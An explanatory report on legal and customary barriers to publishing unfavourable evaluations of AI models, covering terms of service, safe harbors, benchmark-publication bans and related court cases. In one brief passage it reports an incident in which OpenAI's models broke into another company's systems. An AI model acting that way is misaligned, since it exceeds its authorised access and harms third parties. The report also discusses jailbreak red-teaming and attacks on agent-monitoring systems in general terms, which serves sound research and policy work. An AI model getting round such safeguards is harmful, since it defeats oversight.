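# Legal and norm barriers to publishing adverse findings about competitors' AI models

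## What can stop an unfavorable test result from being published?

Academics, journalists, hobbyists, specialist evaluation groups and competing developers all test companies' AI models. An *adverse finding* is a test result that reflects badly on a named AI model or its developer. For example, a test may show that a model explains how to make a poison when a user phrases the request as fiction, or that it invents court cases more often than a cheaper competitor does. No single law governs who may publish such findings. The obstacles come from the contracts that users accept, from statutes on hacking, copyright and trade secrets that legislators mostly wrote to address other problems, and from unwritten customs.

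Most of the leading AI models run on their developers' computers, so testers need an account, which the developer can close. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) compares AI with social media, where companies had already made outside research difficult, and argues that AI developers have even more control. Social media posts are often public, whereas a chatbot's answer appears only to the person who asked.

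*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides computing power and access. The paper adds that evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests and to continue their work over time. Freedom to publish is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a researcher who loses their account may have no results to publish.

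### An invented example

The following hypothetical case is also used in later sections. A university laboratory writes 1,000 prompts, each asking for help with something harmful that a model ought to refuse. Some ask directly, and others use a trick to get the model to comply. The laboratory sends the prompts to two models from different companies and counts a failure whenever a model helps. Model X fails on 120 prompts and Model Y on 30. Model Y's developer, which competes directly with Model X's developer, then runs the same prompts on both models and gets the same counts.

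This is a *cross-model evaluation*, which runs the same test on models from several developers and compares the results. Model X failed 12% of the time and Model Y 3%. If we treat the prompts as a random sample of such requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way for Model X and about one for Model Y, so chance does not explain the gap. Both testers have an adverse finding about Model X and a less striking one about Model Y, which still failed 30 times, and both would like to publish.

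### Why developers set limits

Developers set most of their limits in the *terms of service*, the contract a user accepts to use a model. One part of that contract, the *usage policy*, lists the uses and kinds of output the developer forbids. A user who breaks the usage policy breaks the contract, and the developer can close the account or, in principle, sue. These terms change often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revises its policy every year, and the current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

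The obvious reason for such rules is to prevent misuse. Anthropic explained its latest revision by citing state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. But these rules can also hinder researchers, because a good safety test resembles misuse. A researcher testing whether a model refuses to give a poison recipe may type the same words as someone who wants the recipe.

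Developers also worry about copying through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation and benchmarking both begin with sending many prompts and saving the answers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users (business customers have separate terms), forbid automated extraction of output and the use of output to develop competing models. A thousand prompts would make a very small training set, but a company that sees a competitor's script collecting answers has some reason to ask whether they will be used for training.

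A test can also mislead. As Longpre and colleagues pointed out, an outsider who sees a refusal often cannot tell whether a separate filter caught the question, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the answer. Suppose a filter in front of Model Y stopped 90 prompts that the model would have answered. Without the filter, Model Y would have failed 120 times, as often as Model X. The filter would then account for the whole published gap. Customers might well want to know about that gap, but anyone who concluded from it that Model Y had the better safety training would be mistaken.

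Developers also have a less respectable motive. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that fear of exposing flaws in their products keeps most companies from empowering outside researchers. It is hard to tell how much that fear explains any given restriction, since the same clause can serve several purposes.

Still, the stated reasons do not all support the same restrictions. Misuse and copying are reasons to control who sends which prompts, but much weaker reasons to stop a tester from publishing a failure rate, provided the tester withholds any prompts that would help a wrongdoer. The worry about misleading tests does apply to publication, but others can correct a flawed test more easily once its methods are public.

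### Four stages, from access to aftermath

A finding passes through four stages before it does anyone any good, and it can fail at each.

Developers decide who may use their models and in what form. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). While such a restriction lasts, a laboratory outside the group cannot test the model.

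Testers may also be able to get partial access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI keeps a network of outside testers for *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly. It chooses the members by application and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The barrier at this stage is rejection, and Longpre and colleagues found that access programs frequently did not tell applicants they had been rejected.

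Having an account with an AI developer does not give a tester permission to run every test. Anthropic forbids users to intentionally bypass a model's guardrails without its prior authorization, and gives *jailbreaking*, the use of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as an example. The trick prompts in the invented test would need that authorization. Two US laws may also apply, though how far either covers ordinary prompting is a separate question. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, allows civil suits over unauthorized access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over circumventing the locks on copyrighted works.

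Some barriers at this stage are technical, and a tester may not notice them. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, automatic filters sent flagged requests on subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models, and at first it did not show users when those limits applied. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized two days after the release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). A tester who does not know about such measures can publish results from a weaker or restricted system as if they came from the full model.

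The developer may object that publishing the result breaks a contract. The tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement or accepted a *benchmark-publication ban*, a clause that forbids customers from publishing performance tests of a product. The developer may also argue that the report reveals a *trade secret*, valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It may also sue for *product disparagement*, the claim that a false statement about a product caused its seller financial loss.

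Custom as well as law can affect publication at this stage. In software security, *coordinated disclosure* means that the finder tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes after an agreed or fixed period. Anthropic's disclosure policy follows this pattern for vulnerabilities in its systems. CyberScoop reported that the company supports the researcher's right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. When Longpre and colleagues compared notes with fellow researchers about other AI failures, impressions of the custom varied widely, both on whether to warn the developer before publishing and on whether to release the prompts with the findings. In the invented case, it is not obvious that the university owes Model X's developer advance notice of a failure rate. If it does, it presumably owes Model Y's developer the same.

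After publication, a developer can sue, close the tester's account, or not invite the tester back. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend users whose use of its services "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", and lets them appeal. The clause covers use of the service, which does not include publishing a critical article, but a researcher would have to argue this after the account was closed. Developers have suspended researchers' accounts in the past. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a pressure that is less visible than lawsuits and suspensions. Assessors who need a developer's cooperation to test its future models may avoid or soften findings that could put that cooperation at risk.

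Fear of the last stage can stop people from starting a project. A *chilling effect* is the loss of lawful and useful research or speech because people fear the consequences. It is difficult to measure because a test that nobody ran leaves no record.

### What the test found

The available protections depend heavily on the type of finding. A *security flaw* lets someone reach accounts, data or functions beyond their permission. An *unsafe behavior* is harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon, from a model that nobody has broken into. A *poor comparative score* means that the model does worse than another on the same test, which need not involve any malfunction. In the invented test, Model X's 120 failures are unsafe behaviors, and its 12% against 3% is a poor comparative score. The test found no security flaws.

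Security research has by far the best protection of any kind of testing. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. In AI, "good-faith research" has a broader sense: testing meant to improve safety or public knowledge and carried out so as to avoid harm. It is unclear whether the department's policy covers all such testing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

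Company programs also favor security research. Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing and that most of the protection covered only security research. OpenAI has since gone further. In March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays outsiders for reporting certain harmful behaviors, while cases of access beyond a user's permission go to its separate security program. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Falling outside a reward program does not make a test unlawful, but the program then gives the tester no assurance.

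A *safe harbor* would supply that assurance. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise or rule that researchers who follow stated conditions will not face legal action. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise that these researchers will not lose their accounts or access. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed both for AI in 2024, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed them as proposals, along with a legal right to publish critical findings.

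### Who ran the test

The university and the maker of Model Y have identical numbers but face different barriers to publishing them. An evaluator working under contract with the developer faces a third set of barriers.

The *independent researcher* has no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service, so no one at the company reads the draft or has to approve the conclusions. However, the researcher's access is limited, usually to the model's answers, and comes through an ordinary account. People who argue for safe harbors usually have this kind of researcher in mind.

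The *contracted evaluator* sees far more. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind. It also describes a second, in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident where OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Even in that assessment, the evaluators could not query the model involved.

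Access of this depth comes with an agreement about confidentiality and publication, and its terms determine how independent the work is. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge developers' concern that an evaluator with this access may come across trade secrets by accident or uncover improprieties that lead to legal trouble.

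The *rival developer* has money, engineers and lawyers, and often knows better than any academic where a model is likely to break. But it profits when the result is bad, which makes good faith hard to show. A company that runs the 1,000 prompts to advertise Model Y is not using the results "primarily to promote security or safety", in the Justice Department's words, even if every number is correct and publication benefits the public. Its tests may also look like preparation for distillation, and false advertising law applies once the numbers appear in its marketing. Because the rival sells its own model, Model X's developer can retaliate by publishing results from 1,000 different prompts of a kind that Model Y handles badly.

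## What do AI companies' terms of service forbid?

Anyone who opens an account to test a model accepts several documents at once. ChatGPT users agree to OpenAI's Terms of Use, in force since January 1, 2026, which also commit them to its usage policies, service terms and publication policy. A laboratory that sends prompts by script normally uses the *API*, the interface through which other software reaches a model, and accepts a business contract, the Services Agreement, instead of the Terms of Use. Anthropic also has separate consumer and commercial terms, but its Usage Policy applies to everyone. A laboratory comparing five companies' models has to read five sets of documents, and they keep changing. OpenAI and Anthropic both put new usage policies into force in November 2026, eight days apart.

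### How the rules differ between companies

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists 127 distinct uses that at least one of 30 developers prohibited. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and that of Writer, a start-up, 14. Twenty-six policies expressly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. These counts are a better measure of a policy's detail than of its strictness, because one ban on anything harmful may forbid as much as twenty narrow ones. Klyman also noted that the policies generally restrict requests to generate prohibited content, not requests to classify it, so a tester may usually ask a model whether a paragraph is hateful but not ask it to write a hateful one.

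The survey included open-weight models, which also have usage policies. Meta put the usage policy for Llama 2 into the model's license, and more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used that license. A researcher who downloads such a model accepts a list of forbidden uses, even though there is no account for a company to suspend.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, studied what AI companies' terms mean for researchers. In November 2025 they collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They listed the clauses in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, then compared the other four companies' terms with that list and added any clauses it lacked. They sorted the clauses into 15 broad categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. The ranking partly reflects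 how the categories were chosen, since they came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings.

All five companies studied had rules against abusing the platform, and these often banned breaching guardrails. Google's rules were the hardest to pin down because it had a general policy on generative AI, terms for the Gemini API and wider terms for its APIs. xAI sends disputes to Texas and DeepSeek sends them to Hangzhou, so a laboratory that evaluates several companies' models can face claims in several places.

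Davidson and colleagues concluded that research on breaking through guardrails would be prohibited, even if it wasn't called red teaming. They also found rules that block evaluation by accident. Anthropic, for example, forbids most uses of its models to infer people's emotions. This may protect the public from intrusive products, but it also hinders researchers who want to show that a model reads emotions badly. The paper mentions job interviews and police interviews as settings where outsiders ought to examine AI systems but some companies' terms currently prevent it.

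Davidson and colleagues describe five companies in a single month, and they did not interview researchers about whether the clauses had stopped anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their usage policies.

### Harmful output and safeguards

OpenAI has the most direct clause against safety testing. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, list "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" as forbidden uses, along with terrorism and real-money gambling. The ban on unsolicited safety testing applies even if the tester doesn't circumvent anything, and the policies define neither "unsolicited" nor "safety testing". Read literally, it covers a pharmacist who asks ChatGPT forty plain questions about drug interactions to see whether any answer is dangerous. The ban is at least a year old, since OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) already contained it.

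The current policies also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a different section, on training and developing models. The permission applies "within these boundaries", which most naturally means the limits set out in that section, so it is hard to read as an exemption from the ban on safety testing. OpenAI probably means that anyone may measure how well a model does mathematics, but that testing whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent requires an invitation. Much useful work is harder to classify. A test of how often a model invents court cases, for example, could be either a benchmark or a safety test.

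By contrast, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API in its *Sharing & publication policy*, an older text with sample wording that still refers to GPT-3. The policy gives "safety or bias problems" as a reason for wanting outside evaluation. The May 2025 OpenAI Services Agreement ranks documents in case they conflict, but it gives the usage policies and the publication policy the same rank. A researcher could cite the publication policy when appealing a suspension, but relying on it beforehand would be risky.

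OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do and what safeguards it has. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use. Tests within the scope of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty presumably count as solicited, but that scope is narrow.

Anthropic does not ban safety testing as such, but it prohibits bypassing guardrails without authorization and lists "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as one way of doing so. That wording covers more than the word "jailbreaking" suggests, including a direct request for a poison recipe. A tester could argue that a plain question bypasses nothing, because the model either refuses or apparently has no guardrail against answering. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic decides whether to accept it when it reviews the account.

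The same policy exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns, has the owner's permission to test, or reaches through an authorized bug bounty or disclosure program. But this exemption is in the section on breaking into computers and networks, and the rule on guardrails is in another section. Researchers can therefore use Claude to attack their own servers, but they still need Anthropic's authorization to try to bypass Claude's guardrails.

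Anthropic forbids a laboratory testing Claude from spreading prohibited prompts over several accounts to avoid detection. If Anthropic bans one researcher, a colleague may not lend that person another account to finish the test. Anthropic also forbids using its products to get around the guardrails or terms of other platforms. Red-teamers often have one model write adversarial prompts for another, so a laboratory that used Claude for this could breach Anthropic's policy while testing another developer's model.

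### Training and competing models

Bans on building competing models are meant to prevent copying, but they also restrict what testers may do with the answers they collect. OpenAI expanded its ban in November 2026, describing the change in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) as a clarification of existing restrictions. The policy forbids using OpenAI's models or outputs to prepare training data for a substitute model, provide scores or rankings for training it, or select its training examples. The ban applies even to people who do not train the model themselves, and it expressly covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses for training.

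An ordinary evaluation can run into this type of clause when a laboratory has many thousands of answers to grade and trains a small model to sort them into refusals and failures. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement has a "Permitted Exception" for models that classify or organize data, provided the customer does not distribute them or offer them commercially to others. The laboratory could therefore build its grader, but if it released the grader so that others could check the results, it would lose the exception and would have to argue that the grader did not compete with OpenAI's products.

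Anthropic's Usage Policy is stricter. It forbids using Claude's outputs to train "an AI model" without authorization, whether or not that model competes with Claude, and makes no exception for research.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which apply to API customers, restrict why customers may access its services, not only what they do with the outputs. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the version effective June 17, 2025 states that customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". Anthropic's terms for schools use the same words. A company that tests Claude to find out where its own model lags behind could breach this clause even if it never trains on Claude's answers.

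In 2024 Klyman observed that developers were using these policies to exclude competitors and particular industries. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's November 2026 revision clarified that the Usage Policy does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. A rival developer can therefore be a customer, subject to the restriction on building competing products.

### Reverse engineering and extraction

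OpenAI forbids individual users from reverse engineering its services or trying to discover their "underlying components", including models and algorithms. Its Services Agreement of May 2025 has a similar rule and also forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks", meaning attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. A test that only counts good and bad answers breaks neither rule.

A more careful test might breach the clause, because it would try to discover how the service works inside. To be fair to Model X, the university in the invented example would want to know whether a filter explained Model Y's better score, perhaps by rewording prompts until it could tell the filter's refusals from the model's own. The clause discourages this follow-up, which would make the published comparison more accurate. Research on hidden reasoning has a similar problem. OpenAI forbids attempts to extract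 "protected reasoning" through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards, so a tester who suspects that a model's visible explanation differs from its actual reasoning has few permitted ways to check.

Neither rule exempts research. OpenAI's bans on reverse engineering apply except where the law prohibits such restrictions, so they may be narrower in some countries than in others.

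OpenAI's ban on automated extraction by individual users matters more in daily practice. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise restrict scraping and automated access without an API key. API users normally work with scripts, and the May 2025 Services Agreement prohibits extracting data only by methods the service does not permit. Most laboratories can therefore avoid the problem by paying for the API. But the API may not behave like the consumer app, which can have its own instructions and filters. A researcher who wants to know what ordinary users see may have to type or paste the prompts by hand. At one minute per prompt, entering 1,000 prompts in each of two apps would take about 33 hours.

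### Publishing benchmark results

OpenAI does not ban customers from publishing benchmarks. Its Terms of Use, current usage policies and *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain no such clause, and neither did the May 2025 Services Agreement. ConductAtlas records a later version of that agreement, effective January 1, 2026. OpenAI also gives users ownership of most output, which removes one objection to printing a model's answers in a paper.

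Anthropic's Usage Policy does not ban publishing benchmark results either, and neither does the list of forbidden uses in its Commercial Terms. Davidson and colleagues' 15 categories do not show whether Google, xAI and DeepSeek have such a ban, because none of the categories covers publishing test results. At the two companies whose wording is clear, then, the terms mostly hinder collecting adverse findings rather than publishing them. Database companies have often done the opposite, letting customers run any test but forbidding them to publish the results.

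Other clauses can still complicate publication. OpenAI gives users ownership of ChatGPT's output, but not its voice output, which they may not distribute as a standalone recording. A researcher who finds that the voice assistant gives dangerous advice may report the failure rate and describe the conversation, but may not post the audio as a separate file.

The "No Publicity" clause of the May 2025 Services Agreement also forbids each party to put the other's name or logo on its website, media or marketing materials without written permission. Its evident purpose is to stop companies from advertising their business relationship, but taken literally it would cover a results table on a customer's website that names OpenAI. A university could argue that it was only naming a model in a research report. That argument would be weaker for a competitor that put the table in an advertisement.

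Anthropic's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas dates to October 8, 2025, have a catch-all clause on conduct that could harm the company, including "reputational harms". Any adverse finding might cause such harm. The clause concerns how people use Claude, so reading it as a ban on publishing articles about Claude would be a stretch, but a cautious university lawyer would probably still ask about it.

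### Who may have access

Some restrictions depend on where the tester is. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars business customers from using the API outside a list of supported countries. Anthropic has a similar policy and also forbids customers to help others get around it. Neither company's rule makes an exception for research, so a researcher in an unsupported country cannot repeat a published test, and a colleague elsewhere who ran the prompts for them might be breaking the rule too.

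Which contract applies also depends on the customer's location. OpenAI has separate consumer terms for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Its May 2025 business agreement specified Irish law and the courts of Dublin for customers in those places, and Californian law and courts in San Francisco for other customers.

OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power their own features. A public website where visitors send one prompt to several chatbots and vote on the answers looks more like the first kind of service. Such a site is also a way of evaluating models against each other, and its operator would need OpenAI's approval to include OpenAI's models.

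Developers choose who tests their unreleased or restricted models. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to use forthcoming models, including o3-mini, "only for safety research purposes". This contract requires an activity that the general policy forbids. In return, OpenAI could review the researchers' prompts and the model's answers, and could withdraw access. A tester admitted to one of Anthropic's programs for adjusted safeguards would be testing a model with different safeguards from the one most customers use.

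### The university and the rival

Suppose Model X came with OpenAI's terms and Model Y with Anthropic's. Sending 1,000 harmful requests is safety testing on any reading of the terms, so the university would breach Model X's terms with its first prompt unless the developer had invited the test. The trick prompts would breach both companies' terms, and the direct ones might breach Model Y's as well. All these breaches would occur while the laboratory was collecting answers, and publishing the figures of 12% and 3% afterwards would not breach either company's terms further.

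To stay within the rules, the university needs permission from both companies, and a refusal from either ends the comparison. The developer that expects the worse score has more reason to refuse.

Model Y's developer needs only one permission, because it owns the other model. But it could also breach rules on competing models, which are unlikely to affect the university. Suppose its engineers find that Model X refused most of the 30 prompts on which Model Y failed. They can retrain Model Y on their own list of failures, but they break OpenAI's rule if they use Model X's refusals as examples of good answers or to decide which prompts to train on. If the roles were reversed and the rival were testing Claude, Anthropic could object earlier, on the ground that the rival had sought access to improve a competing product. The rival could reply that it only wanted to publish the results. To make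 that credible, it would have to keep its testers away from the people who train its models, which would somewhat hinder its own safety work.

The university could breach the training rule indirectly by giving its transcripts to Model Y's developer to train on. Posting them online so that others can check the grading is less clearly a breach, because OpenAI's wording covers outputs "supplied for those training purposes" and the university would have a different purpose. The university might prefer to publish the failure rates and release the transcripts only on request.

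The May 2025 Services Agreement also capped the damages OpenAI could claim from a customer. A customer who broke the use restrictions could owe indirect losses, including lost profits, but the total could not exceed what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. That might be a trivial sum for a laboratory that had bought little more than 1,000 answers. However, the cap did not apply to willful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that deliberately trying to get past its safeguards qualified. Individuals have no such cap under the current Terms of Use, which limit only OpenAI's liability.

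## Can a contract lawfully silence a test result?

To win damages for breach of contract, a company must show that it had a valid agreement with the tester, that the tester broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. In the invented example, Model X's developer could probably show the first two against the university. Loss would be harder to show, because the university paid for the answers it received and any serious harm came later, when customers read that Model X had failed 12% of the time.

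### Agreement and breach

US courts hold people to online terms fairly readily. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats three kinds of online contract. "Clickwrap" contracts, which users must expressly accept, are binding, but "browsewrap" contracts, whose terms are only posted somewhere on the website, are not. Courts may or may not enforce a "sign-in-wrap", which has a notice beside the button stating that use is subject to the terms. Henderson and Lemley found that ChatGPT used a sign-in-wrap and that Claude required users to accept its terms before creating an account. A laboratory that opened an account to send 1,000 prompts would struggle to deny that it had agreed to the terms.

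A tester without an account can more easily dispute the agreement. People often upload copies of open-weight models without the original license, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms. Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, which collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in.

A contract also binds only those who made it. If the university gave its results to a newspaper, Model X's developer would have no contract claim against the newspaper merely for printing them. The developer might still have one against the university, or against a newspaper that had arranged the test to get around the terms.

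Breach is easy to prove against a safety tester when the terms forbid unsolicited safety testing or bypassing guardrails, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do.

### Loss from bad publicity

To be recoverable in contract, a loss generally has to be one the parties could have foreseen when they made the agreement, and it must not depend too heavily on other people's independent decisions. The university's breach did in one sense cause any lost sales, since there would have been no results to publish without the forbidden prompts. But sales lost after a bad review also depend on what customers independently decide.

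X, the social media company formerly called Twitter, tested this kind of claim when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023. CCDH, a nonprofit, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping (collecting data automatically). X claimed to have lost "at least tens of millions of dollars" in advertising, partly because of the reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

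On March 25, 2024, Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024) and did not allow X to redraft its complaint. He also granted CCDH's motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts throw out weak lawsuits over speech at an early stage.

Breyer found several faults with the damages X wanted. The advertisers had decided for themselves to leave, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Dismissal of X's Suit 'Huge Win' for Holding Social Media Accountable* (2024). MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Defeat Musk Suit Over Critical Reports* (2024) reports that Breyer also pointed out that CCDH had accepted the terms before Elon Musk bought the platform and changed its content moderation. CCDH could hardly have foreseen then that advertisers would leave over those changes. Breyer also had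 a constitutional objection, which was that X was seeking publication damages, meaning compensation for losses caused by how readers react to what someone publishes, without having to prove anything false. His order applied the same objection to X's tort claims, which are claims for civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

The foreseeability argument would help AI testers less than it helped CCDH, because a laboratory that opens an account to look for dangerous answers can easily foresee that the results may embarrass the developer. The other two objections would apply about as strongly as they did for CCDH, since Model X's customers also make up their own minds and the 12% figure is true.

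X appealed, arguing that Breyer had turned a "garden-variety" contract and tort case into a free speech case, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, has filed briefs supporting CCDH. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the judges appeared skeptical of X's case, though questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to the ruling. One judge questioned X's contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

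Until the Ninth Circuit rules, the dismissal is one trial judge's decision, which other courts may follow or ignore. If the Ninth Circuit upholds it on the damages question, the ruling will bind the federal trial courts in San Francisco, where OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement sent most disputes with customers outside Europe. The court could also decide the appeal on narrower grounds and leave the damages question open.

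X's terms prohibited scraping, not criticism, so X had to link its lost advertising to a breach that happened before anyone read the reports. A company whose contract forbids publication has an easier argument, because the publication that broke the contract also led to the lost sales. The customer's right to free speech may not help much, because courts often enforce promises to keep quiet. Henderson and Lemley quote the legal scholar Jeffrey Steven Gordon's remark that "contract almost always wins" when freedom of contract conflicts with freedom of speech.

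### The DeWitt clause

Database companies have used this kind of ban since the 1980s. It is named after David DeWitt, who was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin when he and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote one of the first standard tests of database speed. DeWitt recalled in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that they began in 1981 because they needed a way to evaluate an experimental database machine. They filled tables with up to 10,000 rows of artificial data, so that they knew how much of a table each query should return, and wrote 32 queries covering basic operations such as selecting, combining and deleting records. They also tested commercial products and published the results with the products' names, showing that Oracle's database was very slow.

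Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, reported DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of the department and told him to fire DeWitt, which the university did not do. DeWitt's own chapter on the benchmark gives a milder account, in which an unnamed chief executive repeatedly complained to the department's chairman that the researchers had not represented his product fairly. Luu, in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, treats the attempted firing as hearsay, along with a story that Oracle then refused to hire Wisconsin graduates. But the contract clause certainly spread. DeWitt told Dyck that "everybody" soon added a ban on publishing performance numbers, except IBM, which still had none in 2002.

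DeWitt thought naming the products had made the benchmark matter. Companies fixed the weaknesses it exposed, and the large performance gaps measured in 1983 gradually disappeared. Members of the team later wrote two benchmarks for databases with many simultaneous users. Partly to avoid another fight, they tested only one system with each, and companies ignored both benchmarks. DeWitt came to regret this caution, though he also suspected that the later benchmarks failed to catch on because they did not give each system a single score. He was judging his own work, and databases would no doubt have become faster anyway. Still, his account is a useful example of what a cross-model evaluation can achieve by naming the products it tests.

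Some companies have dropped the clause. Databricks (2021) removed it from its terms and urged the rest of the industry to do the same, while advertising its own record on an industry benchmark. Oracle has kept its ban, according to Luu.

### *New York v. Network Associates*

According to the legal news service Out-Law, a magazine published a review of six firewalls in 1999 that was unfavorable to the one made by Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus products. Network Associates objected that the magazine had broken a rule against publishing reviews or benchmark results without the company's permission. New York's attorney general investigated and sued the company in 2002.

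Network Associates had printed the rule on its disks and download page, in a list headed "other rules and regulations". The rule was not in the license agreement, which was, by its own terms, the entire agreement between the company and the user. The attorney general argued that the heading misled customers, because no law or regulation banned reviews. In January 2003 Judge Marilyn Shafer agreed that the wording was deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it, according to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003). She also told the company to count the copies it had sold with the rule, so that the court could set a penalty.

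The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) reported that the court found the ban unenforceable because it was separate from the license. The court did not explain its reasons, according to *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, a commentary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. FindLaw explained that the court did not rule that every ban on reviews is invalid. A company that put the same ban in its license agreement, without the misleading heading, would avoid both problems. The decision also doesn't bind other judges, because the New York Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name.

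Network Associates replaced the ban with a request that testers contact it first to check that they had the current version. AI developers could reasonably ask for the same, since they often update their models and a published score can soon be out of date. This deals with the risk of misleading results without giving the company a veto over publication.

A 2002 amendment to a model law on software contracts went further than Shafer by making contract terms unenforceable if they prohibited an "end-user licensee" from lawful public discussion of generally available software. FindLaw noted that only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by then, and that magazine reviewers might not count as end users. The amendment also applied to copies of software, but most people who test AI models send prompts over the internet and never receive a copy.

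### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress has since banned some of these clauses nationwide. The *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* covers standard contracts that a seller imposes on an individual who has no real chance to negotiate. Any term that prohibits, restricts or penalizes that individual's reviews of the seller's goods, services or conduct is void from the start. Offering a contract with such a term is also unlawful, and the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities can enforce the Act.

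The Act defines a protected communication as a "review, performance assessment of, or other similar analysis". A benchmark fits that definition well. If an AI company told individual subscribers not to publish test results, the ban would almost certainly be void.

But the Act covers only reviews by "an individual who is party to a form contract", and the contract must have been imposed on an individual. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that contracts between businesses are probably not covered. A rival developer that buys API access as a company therefore gets little or no protection, and a university that signs as an institution probably doesn't either. A professor who pays for a personal account has a much better claim, even when the research is part of the job, because the Act does not require individuals to be acting in a private capacity.

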